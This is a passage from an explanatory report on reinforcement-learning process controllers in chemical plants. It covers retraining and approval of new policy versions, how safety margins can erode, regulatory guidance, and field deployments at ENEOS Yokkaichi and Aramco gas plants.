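Much of this difficulty disappears if RL tunes an existing controller instead of replacing it. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) treats controller tuning as one of the two main uses of RL, alongside learning a control policy directly.

Brandner and Lucia compared both uses on a simulated semi-batch polymerization reactor. Operators commonly run these reactors by a recipe, such as "increase the feed at this rate until the total mass reaches that value". The recipe in the study had three phases and 14 numbers, including temperature setpoints and the tuning of the feedback controllers. The RL policy set these numbers based on the reactor's state, and the recipe and its simple controllers then ran the reactor.

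The researchers trained 288 policies to control the reactor directly, but only 58 finished all 50 test batches within the time allowed. Two of those 58 broke limits in fewer than 5% of the states they visited, and the better one did so in 1.54% of states, or about six times per batch. The best recipe-tuning policy for each of three reward functions broke no limits in any of the 50 batches, and all three finished more than an hour faster on average than a fixed, manually tuned recipe. The other baselines, that fixed recipe and a nonlinear MPC controller with a perfect model, each broke limits in at most 0.03% of states.

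The direct and recipe-tuning policies both learned about limits through penalties, so how the limits were encoded does not explain the difference. Brandner and Lucia attribute it to the recipe's structure, which leaves the policy fewer decisions to make and keeps even its early attempts reasonable. An operator can also read the chosen numbers before a phase begins. However, 50 batches without a violation are only modest evidence of safety, because a policy that broke a limit in 6% of batches would still have roughly a 5% chance of achieving that result. The experiment was also entirely simulated, and it used a batch process rather than a refinery unit that runs continuously for years.

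For continuous plants, the closest equivalent is to place RL above MPC. Bloor and colleagues describe one design in which an RL agent sets an economic schedule and MPC carries it out within the constraints, and another in which the agent updates the MPC's model as the catalyst loses activity. They expect RL to succeed mainly by adding to existing control systems rather than replacing them.

How well this protects the margin depends on which settings the RL agent may change. If it only proposes setpoints, the operator limits remain in the MPC controller, and an operator can still tighten them. If it can also adjust the back-off or the penalties on soft limits, it could respond to a higher product price by running closer to the limit, as the policy in the penalty example did. The refinery could at least record each change to the back-off and penalties, and engineers could bound how far the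 agent may move them.

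## What changes when the policy keeps retraining?

Engineers can spend months testing a reinforcement-learning policy and learning how it responds to upsets. Retraining produces a different policy, so some of what they learned may no longer be true. The risk depends largely on who approves the new version and on what evidence.

### Four ways to run a learned policy

The simplest option is to freeze the policy's weights after installation. Engineers can also retrain the policy on a schedule, perhaps every few months, and review each new version before installing it. With automatic retraining, software decides instead of engineers, and installs any version that passes a set of release tests. The policy can also learn on the live plant, where its weights change as it runs, so there is no finished version to test.

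| Arrangement | What approves a new version | Closest refinery practice |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | There are no new versions | MPC between model updates |
| Scheduled retraining with review | An engineer | Fitting a new MPC model to fresh plant data |
| Automatic retraining with release tests | Software | Automated adaptive MPC, which vendors were still developing in 2015 |
| Learning on the live plant | Nothing | MPC's bias correction, in a very limited form |

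MPC in refineries has mostly resembled a frozen policy with occasional reviewed updates. The bias correction changes at every interval, but unlike retraining, it can't reverse the predicted effect of opening a valve. Decades of MPC therefore provide little evidence about controllers that rewrite themselves without a person checking the result.

Some developers already offer controllers that update regularly. appliedAI's *ProcessRLC Autonomous Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes one that updates its learned model of the plant at set intervals and lets the operator change the reward after training. This is the developer's own account, and it does not mention who checks the updates.

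### The case against freezing

A plant changes over time even if its controller stays the same. In a Japanese survey by Kano and colleagues (2010), a third of users were troubled by declining MPC performance. Forbes and colleagues list changes in feedstock, worn instruments and equipment, and new operating strategies as reasons for this decline.

Freezing a policy makes it easier to check but not necessarily safer, because a policy that isn't retrained can still use up margin when the plant changes. Suppose engineers trained a policy when an extra unit of air raised the regenerator temperature by 2 °C, and an extra unit now raises it by 3 °C. At 713 °C, with an operator limit of 718 °C, the policy adds 2 units of air. That would once have brought the temperature to 717 °C, but it now brings it to 719 °C. A version trained on recent data would add less air.

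### How adaptive MPC gets a new model

Adaptive MPC is the process industries' form of retraining. Software first looks for signs that the model no longer fits, such as growing prediction errors. It then adds small steps to the manipulated variables while MPC keeps running, because ordinary operation may not reveal how each variable affects the others. According to Forbes and colleagues, the commercial tools vary the size of the steps to get a clear enough response, and try to keep every variable within its limits.

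At a Saudi Aramco refinery, one such test moved seven inputs at once on a catalytic reformer, a unit that makes high-octane gasoline components. It took about four days, much less time than the original test, which was run with the controller off. Engineers began building models after the first day.

The software estimates how uncertain each new model is and how well it predicts. An engineer then compares the new model with the previous one and tries to work out what changed in the plant. Most packages can load an approved model into the running controller automatically. Forbes and colleagues still wanted an engineer involved, partly because the tools for discarding bad data were immature and the automated estimates of time delays were sometimes wrong.

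Engineers make this review easier by using simple models where they can. In these models, each effect has a size, a delay and a time constant, and someone who isn't a control expert can judge whether those three numbers are plausible. Nobody can do that with the tens of thousands of weights in a policy like the ordinary one Braniff and Tian tested. A reviewer instead has to run the old and retrained policies through the same simulated situations and compare what they do, and will miss any difference those situations don't bring out.

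In 2015, Forbes and colleagues also thought most chemical processes change too slowly to need fast, automatic adaptation. They were writing about MPC models, but their view weakens the case for learning on the live plant. If a catalyst ages over many months, a reviewed update every quarter may be enough.

### When the data contain too little information

Control researchers learned decades ago that continuous updating can make a stable plant unstable. The trouble starts when the plant is running smoothly. Suppose an adaptive controller estimates the effect b of a unit of air from

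change in temperature = b × change in air + noise

where b is really 2 and the noise is at most 0.3 °C either way. A deliberate test step of 2 units changes the temperature by 3.7 to 4.3 °C, which gives an estimate of b between 1.85 and 2.15. In smooth operation the air flow might change by only 0.05 units. The temperature then changes by anything from −0.2 to 0.4 °C, and the estimate can fall anywhere between −4 and 8.

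Averaging many readings helps, but a controller that discards old data to keep up with a changing plant eventually discards the informative readings too. Its estimate of how much each unit of air raises the temperature can then drift, leading to episodes that researchers call bursting. If the true value is 2 °C and the estimate falls to 0.5 °C, the controller adds 6 units of air to raise the temperature by 3 °C, but the temperature rises by 12 °C. This large change provides enough information to bring the estimate back to about 2 °C, and the plant settles until the estimate drifts again.

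A policy that learns on the live plant could have the same problem. If it holds the regenerator near one operating point for months, its recent data will contain almost nothing about upsets. Engineers can keep old upsets in the training data, though the plant may have changed since they happened. They can also perturb the plant on purpose, but a plant at its limits has little room for this. A test that moves the temperature 2 °C in each direction requires a baseline at least 2 °C below the limit until the test ends.

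### How retraining can turn a fixed boundary into a moving one

If the reward, the limits and the plant stay the same, each new policy should have about the same back-off as the last, much as MPC's linear program keeps returning to the same corner. The back-off drifts only if each round of training changes the inputs to the next. The most worrying input is the estimate of how much harm crossing a limit does.

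Suppose the back-off starts at 3σ, three standard deviations below the limit, and each retraining cuts it by 5% if the plant has recorded no harm since the last one. After n retrainings the back-off is

3σ × 0.95ⁿ

| Retrainings | Back-off | Chance that a measurement exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0σ | 0.13% |
| 4 | 2.4σ | 0.7% |
| 8 | 2.0σ | 2.3% |
| 12 | 1.6σ | 5% |
| 24 | 0.9σ | 19% |

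With monthly retraining, the plant goes over its limit about 40 times as often after a year, even though the operator limit hasn't changed and no single cut was large. Real training would not follow such a neat rule, but a team that sets the penalty for violations from plant records could produce a similar result.

The records could easily show no damage. If the plant takes 1,000 independent measurements between retrainings, it exceeds the limit about 194 times in the first 12 rounds. If one violation in 1,000 causes damage, there is an 82% chance that none of the 194 did. Anyone who estimated the average cost of a violation from a record with no damage would put it at zero, even if a damaging violation cost millions.

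The record is even less useful for slow damage. Hydrogen cracked the Anacortes exchanger for years without any instrument detecting it. Under this rule, such damage would not appear in the record until the steel failed, so nothing would stop the cuts until then.

### What would stop the drift?

Counting every exceedance as harm, even if nothing breaks, gives a warning long before an accident. If the rule cuts the back-off by 5% when the plant has exceeded its limit less than 1% of the time, and raises it by 5% otherwise, the back-off moves between about 2.2σ and 2.4σ instead of shrinking indefinitely.

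Safety regulators treat near misses in a similar way. In its *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, expects companies to investigate events that could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release, even if nothing was released. A minute at 1 degree over an operator limit would hardly qualify, so the training data would need a much lower threshold than accident investigators use.

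Engineers could also set a minimum back-off. If the minimum were 2.5σ, the cuts in the example would end at the fourth retraining, and the plant would be over its limit about 0.6% of the time. A minimum in degrees is probably safer than one in standard deviations, because steadier control reduces σ without making unusual upsets smaller.

A run-time filter, or MPC underneath the policy, can enforce a limit that training cannot change. This can keep the plant within the limit even after the policy has lost its own back-off. The protection is weaker if the same retraining also updates the filter's model. Inspection is still needed to find steel that is cracking while the plant runs below the limit.

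### Experiments that come close

No one seems to have published an experiment that repeatedly retrains a process-control policy and tracks its back-off. The nearest evidence comes from controllers that adjust their own limits and from medical software.

In *Adaptive Relaxation based Non-Conservative Chance Constrained Stochastic MPC* (2024), Ghosh, Cortes-Aguirre and colleagues simulated a year of operating a battery in a small power grid with solar panels. The controller kept a running average of how often it had broken the upper and lower limits on the battery's charge, and used that average to decide how far to relax them. They proved that with an idealized controller the violation rate converges to the allowed maximum. For a realistic one, they say, the method encourages this result but cannot guarantee it.

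The battery controller measures every violation, so its boundary eventually stops moving, but only once violations reach the maximum allowed. The paper treats having fewer violations than that as a defect, which it calls over-conservatism. The rule can also make violations more likely between 4 and 9 p.m., when a peak in demand costs the most. A battery's charge is easy to measure, but a refinery could not use this method for damage that it measures once every few years.

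Some adaptive controllers break their limits less often than they are allowed to. In 10,000 simulations reported in *Adaptive MPC with Chance Constraints for FIR Systems* (2018), a controller with an allowed violation probability of 30% had a violation rate of at most about 19%. It also performed better on its control objective than a version designed never to break its limits.

A running average of violations can be slow to reveal that a plant has begun exceeding its limits more often. *Online Constraint Tightening in Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2023) warns that a method based on average violations over time may converge slowly. For example, suppose a plant may exceed its limit in 1% of measurements and has done so in 10 of its first 10,000. If the rate suddenly rises to 5%, the overall average doesn't reach 1% for another 2,250 measurements. Averaging only recent measurements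 would reveal the change sooner.

The closest experiment to the back-off example is about release tests. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated a diagnostic program scored on the share of sick patients it identified and the share of healthy patients it cleared. A new version was acceptable if it was better on at least one of these measures and no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other.

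The researchers then proposed versions that were each 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Two such updates lower both measures by 1.25 points. When the test compared each version only with the last approved one, both measures declined consistently. Feng and colleagues call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials. Bio-creep was under control when each version had to pass against every earlier approved version, with a cap on the expected number of bad approvals.

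Comparing every version only with the original did not work well either. In a second simulation, the proposed versions first improved, then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Many versions that were worse than their predecessors still beat the original, so this test did about as badly as approving everything. Comparing each version with the last approved one gave the best average accuracy in that simulation, which suggests that the stricter tests sacrifice some accuracy.

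A refinery could make the same mistake if its release test compares each new policy only with the current one. Suppose the test approves a more profitable policy as long as it runs the regenerator no more than 0.5 °C hotter than the current policy. Twelve versions could each pass and together raise the temperature by 6 °C. If the test also applied the 0.5 °C limit relative to the original policy, it would reject the second 0.5 °C increase.

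Feng and colleagues designed their proposals to get worse, so they showed that a reasonable-looking test can fail, but not how often it would. Process control does give a reason to expect successive versions to err in the same direction, because using up margin usually earns money. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that the earlier methods for controlling these errors work only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. Engineers retrain a policy largely because the plant has changed, so this condition is least likely to hold when they most need the test.

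### Is a new set of weights a change?

US process safety rules (29 CFR 1910.119(l)) require companies to have written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. They exempt a "replacement in kind", which the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) defines as one that satisfies the design specification. Replacing a worn valve with an identical one therefore needs no review.

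The Environmental Protection Agency has a parallel rule, which J. J. Keller's *Management of change* (2024) reproduces. Before any change, a company has to consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long it will last and who must authorize it.

OSHA counts "computer program revisions" among changes to equipment, which suggests that new weights need a review. A company might reply that a retrained policy is a replacement in kind because it passes the same tests as the old one. Whether that holds depends on how much the specification covers. If it only requires the policy to stay below 718 °C in 99% of simulated minutes, two policies that respond to a blower failure in opposite ways could both satisfy it. OSHA does not seem to have published a ruling on the question.

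The guidance also says that operators need flexibility within the established operating limits, but that running outside them requires a review. If a retrained policy moves the regenerator from 712 to 716 °C, the temperature is still within the operator limit, but two-thirds of the operating margin is gone. If reviews start only when the plant crosses a limit, this change would not trigger one.

OSHA warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent unless somebody enforces a time limit. Retraining adds a new way for them to become permanent. If engineers relax a penalty for one month of high prices and then restore it, later versions of the policy could keep some of the relaxed behavior if they learn by imitating that month's operation.

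Frequent retraining would also make it laborious to review each version. Nightly retraining produces 365 versions a year, which at ten hours per review would take 3,650 hours, or about two full-time jobs. OSHA accepts a checklist for minor changes whose impact is well understood, but engineers can hardly claim to understand the impact of new weights before testing them.

A company could instead get approval for the retraining procedure and release later versions that follow it. The US Food and Drug Administration proposed this for medical software in 2019. A manufacturer would state in advance what it may change and how it will check each change, then release updates without further approval. This avoids most reviews, but it leaves the release test as the main safeguard, and that test has the weaknesses that Feng and colleagues found.

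### Certifying one version at a time

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) presents a more demanding release test for industrial RL policies. Engineers first write a "contract" that describes the conditions a policy must handle, 70% of them normal and 30% stressful in this study. Software then searches for the combinations of problems, such as sensor noise and delays, at which the policy starts to fail. It estimates how often the policy would fail under the contract and adds a safety allowance based on its errors in judging about 500 other policies. It can approve the policy, reject it or abstain. If it abstains, an MPC or simple feedback controller runs the plant.

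In simulations of a paper machine and a standard chemical-plant benchmark, 4.4% of the policies the method approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method. A policy counted as unsafe if it failed in more than 5% of the contract's conditions, so these figures are not accident rates. The mathematical guarantee is looser than the measured result, limiting the probability of approving an unsafe policy only to 10%. Falling back on MPC isn't automatically safe either, since a robust MPC controller had a failure rate of 11.2% on the same measure.

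An unsafe version of the policy can pass even a good test if a refinery uses the test often enough. If each of 12 approved versions had an independent 4.4% chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one was unsafe would be 42%. Successive versions resemble one another, so the real figure could be lower, but they might also share a fault that the test misses every time.

Retraining also poses a more basic problem for the guarantee, which assumes that policies are exchangeable. This means that the new policy could have come from the same pool as the ones used to calibrate the test, in any order. Jang and colleagues built that pool from separate training runs with 18 configurations and different random seeds. They say that non-stationary training violates the assumption. A clear example is a policy that learned from its predecessor's data, on a plant that has since aged.

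Jang and colleagues' results also got worse when the plant's conditions no longer matched the contract. The share of approved policies that were unsafe rose from 4.4% to 7.2% with a 10% mismatch, and to 19.4% with a 30% mismatch. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%. They recommend recalibrating regularly and running the policy for a period in "shadow mode", where it calculates actions without controlling the plant.

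### What official guidance recommends

Government advice on these questions is recent and voluntary. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in 2025 with partners in the US and six other countries. Operational technology is the computing that monitors and controls physical equipment. The guidance recommends limiting how much AI actively controls this equipment without a human in the loop, testing on separate systems before production, and setting thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control.

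CISA is particularly cautious about AI that updates control logic while it runs, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It suggests using safety thresholds or alternative sensors to set points where a person steps in. This advice fits scheduled retraining with review much better than learning on the live plant. CISA also recommends logging an AI system's decisions under the system's own identity. The MPC records at Burnaby showed when a limit had changed but not who had changed it. A separate identity would at least let investigators distinguish the policy's changes from people's.

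Companies will have to work out many of the details themselves. CISA notes that international standards for AI mostly cover office and business computing rather than industrial control. It also considers it an open question whether current methods of explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial plants.

One suggestion in the guidance could make margin erosion harder to detect. CISA says that as companies gain experience, their software thresholds can shift from setpoints to anomaly detection, which looks for departures from normal behavior. If the detector's definition of normal is based on recent data, it will adjust to a slow drift. Suppose the detector raises an alarm when the regenerator is more than 6 °C from last month's average, and each monthly retraining of the policy raises that average by 0.5 °C. After two years the regenerator is running 12 °C hotter, and the drift alone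 has never set off the alarm. If the regenerator had started at 712 °C, its average would have reached a fixed limit of 718 °C after one year.

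## What have learning controllers shown in working plants?

On January 17, 2022, a reinforcement-learning (RL) policy took over two valves on a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. It controlled them for 35 days, until the plant shut down for scheduled maintenance. Yokogawa (2022), the automation company that built the controller, called this a world first, based on its own survey. JSR owned the plant at the time, and ENEOS Materials owns it now.

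The column was still under RL control in 2026, so it offers some evidence on whether the arrangements developed around MPC also work for a learned controller. Most of what is known about it comes from Yokogawa and ENEOS. The latest account, Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, is a Yokogawa-sponsored article about a talk an ENEOS manager gave at Yokogawa's user conference in September 2026.

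### A job that people did by hand

The column separates butadiene, a flammable raw material for rubber, from hydrocarbons that boil at similar temperatures. Waste heat from other processes supplies part of the column's heat, and steam supplies the rest. The waste heat saves money but varies, and rain or snow can also disturb the column. Swings in the liquid level lower the butadiene's quality, so operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the level steady while using as much waste heat as they could.

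The plant had already tried to automate this with its ordinary control system and with advanced process control. Yoshiro Sakura, the ENEOS manager, said the team looked for a task where operators still had to step in often, because it did not want to replace controls that worked.

At Yokkaichi the policy moves the valves directly, which affects what happens when it is off. A refinery unit still has its basic control loops when MPC is off. At Yokkaichi, only people could adjust the valves successfully before the policy was installed, so if it stops, an operator presumably has to go back to adjusting them by hand.

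Operators no longer have to make an adjustment every 15 minutes, which saves them 96 a day, or about 35,000 a year. Yokogawa (2023) counts this as a safety benefit because it reduces workload and human error. That is reasonable for ordinary days, but after four years some operators on shift may have little practice at the task they would have to take over.

### From simulator to live valves

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), from a method for training robots. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, written by a Yokogawa vice president, says FKDPP typically needs only about 30 rounds of trial and error. At Yokkaichi, those rounds took place on a simulator of the plant.

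Engineers then compared the policy's proposed moves with live data and with past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. They also asked veteran operators whether its instructions were satisfactory. If the policy's behavior was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear, the team went back to training.

For the next six months the policy only recommended valve settings. Operators reviewed each one and typed it in if they accepted it. This was a better test than the old records, but it didn't test the moves that operators rejected, which might have been the most informative.

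The policy got direct control in January 2022 for a 35-day test. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls getting several calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, which was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of. According to Sakura, nobody took over manually during the test, and all the product met its specification.

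Operators could stop the policy, but some called to ask first, which suggests that they were less free to override it than the formal rules implied. The companies had also agreed that the test would count as a success only if the column ran for at least 30 days entirely under AI control before the shutdown, so stopping early could have made the test fail. Nothing indicates that anyone refused an operator's request. Still, an operator who has to phone a manager first is in a weaker position than one who can switch off a misbehaving MPC controller and explain later.

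### What keeps the policy within limits

Sakura told the conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." He said that rule-based limits constrain the policy and that the plant's alarms, interlocks and other safety systems remain active. An interlock is logic that blocks an action or forces a shutdown under set conditions. Operators can also turn the policy off and return to conventional control.

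The policy also learned about limits in training. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), Karthik Gopalakrishnan of Yokogawa describes boundaries on the controlled variables and a coded penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the desired result. Such a penalty can't by itself guarantee that the policy will stay within limits, so the rule-based limits and interlocks matter more.

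None of these accounts covers who may change the rule-based limits, or whether anyone has changed them since 2022. This is a serious gap because changing the limits can reduce the protective margin.

Plant staff say the policy holds the column's level within about 5% of its target and that they would like to reduce this to about 2%. As with MPC, steadier control would let the plant run closer to a limit. If the level had to stay below 80%, for example, the target could rise from 75% to 78%. ENEOS wants the steadier level for workload, quality and energy reasons, and has not said it would move the target.

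### What the 40% measures

Yokogawa and ENEOS report that the policy cut steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. The plant had no working MPC on these valves, so the result does not show that RL is better than MPC. Some of the saving may come from adjusting the valves more often than every 15 minutes, which any automatic controller that could control the column could also do.

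A footnote in the 2023 announcement narrows the claim further by defining the baseline as the steam that the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be only part of the steam the column uses. If a column used 100 units of steam and 30 of them went to maintaining the level, a 40% cut would save 12 units. The steam quantities in this example are invented because the announcement gives only the percentage.

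Gopalakrishnan said that the customer, ENEOS, had calculated and approved the figure. ENEOS pays for the steam and has a reason to count it properly, so this is better than a number from the vendor alone. But ENEOS was also a partner in the project and had publicly committed itself to the result, so this is not an independent evaluation.

The safety review had a similar weakness. Hiroshi Tanoguchi of Yokogawa told Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023) that the companies had checked the policy against Japanese government guidelines on the reliability of AI in plants. The Yokogawa manager who proposed the project and the plant-side manager he approached had both served on the committee that wrote guidelines of this kind for the economy ministry, so they knew the subject well but were applying their own standards to their own project. The guidelines themselves seem sensible.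 FDMA's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, a summary from Japan's fire and disaster agency, says the revised version clarifies how an AI assessment relates to established methods such as HAZOP, in which a team works through what could happen if each flow, temperature or pressure went wrong.

The European chemical company Evonik has reported savings from a more cautious arrangement. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* describes models, announced in November 2026, that recommend operating conditions for a column separating another hydrocarbon, 1-butene. The models are not RL policies, and operators review each recommendation before acting on it. Daily steam use was 6% lower on average after Evonik introduced the display of recommendations in late 2024. This percentage and the earlier one have different baselines, so comparing them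 doesn't show how much closed-loop control adds. Evonik is developing a way to send the models' results to its control systems automatically, which would remove the operators' review unless the company keeps it in some other form.

### New versions since 2022

In April 2022, after the shutdown, a new version of the policy with "even higher stability" went into service. Yokogawa had revised it using data on the first version's behavior and analyses from the plant. The policy that runs the column today is therefore probably different from the one that ran it for the first 35 days.

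This seems to conflict with the 2023 announcement, which lists as a benefit that "the same AI control model could remain in use" after the plant was modified during a routine shutdown. The two accounts might refer to different shutdowns. If they refer to the same one, the announcement may mean only that the old version could have stayed in use. The difference matters because a policy that still works after plant changes without retraining is a more impressive result than one that engineers revised at about the same time.

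Plant staff later said that they were building another version and could go straight back to the current one if it didn't work. This safeguard works best for faults that show up quickly, such as an unsteady level. It would help little if the new version eroded the safety margin so slowly that nobody saw a reason to go back.

So ENEOS practices something close to scheduled retraining with review. This may not always make economic sense. If review takes six months, a plant can install at most two fully reviewed versions a year, even if training takes only 30 rounds on a simulator. Anyone who wants more frequent updates will look for ways to shorten the review. Six months may also be more than a small revision needs, and the accounts do not include how long ENEOS spent checking the version it installed in April 2022.

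### Aramco's gas plants

Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger installation at Saudi Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, where several FKDPP agents control the removal of acid gases. In such units, an amine solution absorbs carbon dioxide and highly poisonous hydrogen sulfide from natural gas. Steam then heats the solution to drive off the gases so that the plant can reuse it.

Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, tested them and introduced them in three phases. It connected them to its existing control system to use the plant's safety functions. In the first results, amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15% and power use by about 5%, the process was steadier, and much less manual intervention was needed. Yokogawa said that a detailed evaluation was still under way. It did not state the baseline for these results or the length of the comparison.

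A saving like this could come from reducing the operating margin. Suppose the incoming gas needs 80 units of amine flow to meet its hydrogen sulfide limit, and cautious operators circulate 100. A 12% cut leaves 88, so the reserve falls from 20 units to 8. If the gas then becomes more sour and needs 92 units, the old setting would have been enough, but the new one is 4 short until the agents raise the flow, which they may well do faster than a person would. The announcement does not define "amine usage", so the saving may also have had another source, such as smaller losses of amine.

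When several agents conflict, one has to give way. In an MPC controller with ranked constraints, engineers could look up which constraints took priority. Yokogawa describes the Fadhili agents as coordinated but does not explain in its announcement how they settle conflicts. It also does not say there whether replacing one agent means testing the others again, which could matter because each agent effectively operates a plant that the others are also changing.

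Aramco has also used RL to optimize a unit that separates natural gas liquids, such as propane and butane. *Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Optimization In Process Industry* (Patel, 2026), a one-page conference abstract by an Aramco engineer, reports that the agent learned the trade-off between production and energy use, and how that trade-off changed with prices.

The trade-off was non-monotonic: pushing further helps up to a point and then hurts. Suppose x units of heat produce liquids worth 12x − x², and each unit of heat costs 4. The profit is 8x − x², which is highest at x = 4. If heat costs 8, the best point drops to 2. An optimizer on such a unit may settle well inside its limits, unlike one that always moves to a corner where limits meet. But if heat costs only 1, the best point rises to 5.5, and a limit at 5 would keep the unit from reaching it. The abstract does not explain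 how the agent treats limits.

The abstract also doesn't say whether the agent learned on the plant itself or in a simulator. It describes RL in general as learning by interacting with an environment, which could be either. It calls for safe, fast-learning and explainable methods, and fast learning would be especially valuable on a live unit, but that is only a hint that the agent learned on one.

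| | ENEOS Materials, Yokkaichi | Aramco, Fadhili | Aramco, natural gas liquids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Butadiene distillation column | Acid gas removal | Fractionation |
| What the policy moves | Two valves | Not stated | Not stated |
| Where it trained | Simulator | Simulator | Not stated |
| Retraining in service | People build and install new versions | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who sets the limits | Rule-based limits, but not stated who may change them | Not stated | Not stated |
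| Fallback | Conventional control, with operators adjusting the valves | Not stated, though existing safety functions remain | Not stated |
| Time in operation | More than four years by September 2026 | Start date not stated, announced in October 2025 | Not stated |
| Results | 40% less steam than manual control used to hold the level | 10 to 15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power | Agent learned the trade-off, no savings given |
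| Who reported them | ENEOS and Yokogawa | Yokogawa, with Aramco's endorsement | An Aramco engineer |

Yokogawa's other examples involve less danger. Gopalakrishnan described a trial at a Japanese brewer that cut fermentation from 336 hours to 240. Tanoguchi mentioned a controller that saves energy on heating and cooling in Yokogawa's own semiconductor factory.

### Does any of these policies retrain without review?

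None of these accounts describes a policy that retrains continuously on a live hazardous unit without anyone checking the new version. At ENEOS, people revise the policy and decide when to install it. Gopalakrishnan said Yokogawa develops its models and trains its agents offsite, which makes unchecked retraining at Fadhili unlikely. However, the company has not said how it updates the agents there. Aramco's fractionation unit is the one possible exception.

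Imubit, another company in this field, sells closed-loop AI control to refineries, and its systems could handle updates differently from Yokogawa and Aramco's.

The ENEOS installation therefore keeps much of the arrangement that refineries built around MPC: limits outside the policy, an operator who can stop it, separate protection, and people who approve changes. Its four years of operation are evidence that a learned policy can work within that arrangement, but they don't show what would happen if the policy kept updating itself and people stopped reviewing each version.

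The ENEOS project also received unusual attention. It took a year and a half and had a government subsidy, weekly online meetings and daily comments from Yokogawa on the plant's data. Later customers may not get as much. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces that from November 19, 2026, the company's main control system will include AI functions as standard and support AI control. Yokogawa had already launched a version for small controllers in 2023. Tanoguchi said that people with no AI expertise could use that version to build a policy, and that the customer would be responsible for safety. He had simpler equipment in mind, such as devices in semiconductor plants. But if the good record at Yokkaichi is due more to the six months of review than to the algorithm, plants that buy the algorithm and shorten the review may not match it.

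### How the operating time compares with MPC

Allowing for the first shutdown, the ENEOS column ran under RL control for about four and a half years between January 2022 and September 2026, or roughly 39,000 hours. The 4,600 MPC applications in Qin and Badgwell's survey, all running at once, would accumulate that much operating time in less than nine hours, or less than twelve if a quarter of them were switched off. Fadhili and any other RL installations add to the RL total, but it would take hundreds of them to change the comparison substantially.

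Four and a half years without an accident is also too short a period to learn much about rare events. By the same calculation as for MPC, it rules out only rates above about one accident every 18 months, which no refinery would tolerate. ENEOS also spent some of those years running versions of the policy it has since replaced, so those years are stronger evidence about how the company trains and checks its policies than about the weights running now.

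Slow damage would take even longer to appear. The Anacortes exchanger took about 38 years to fail, and the oldest of these installations has run for less than five. Tanoguchi said that FKDPP extends the life of furnaces and other heating equipment by avoiding overshoot and unnecessary overheating. As with MPC, the equipment may not last longer if the plant uses the steadier control to run hotter.
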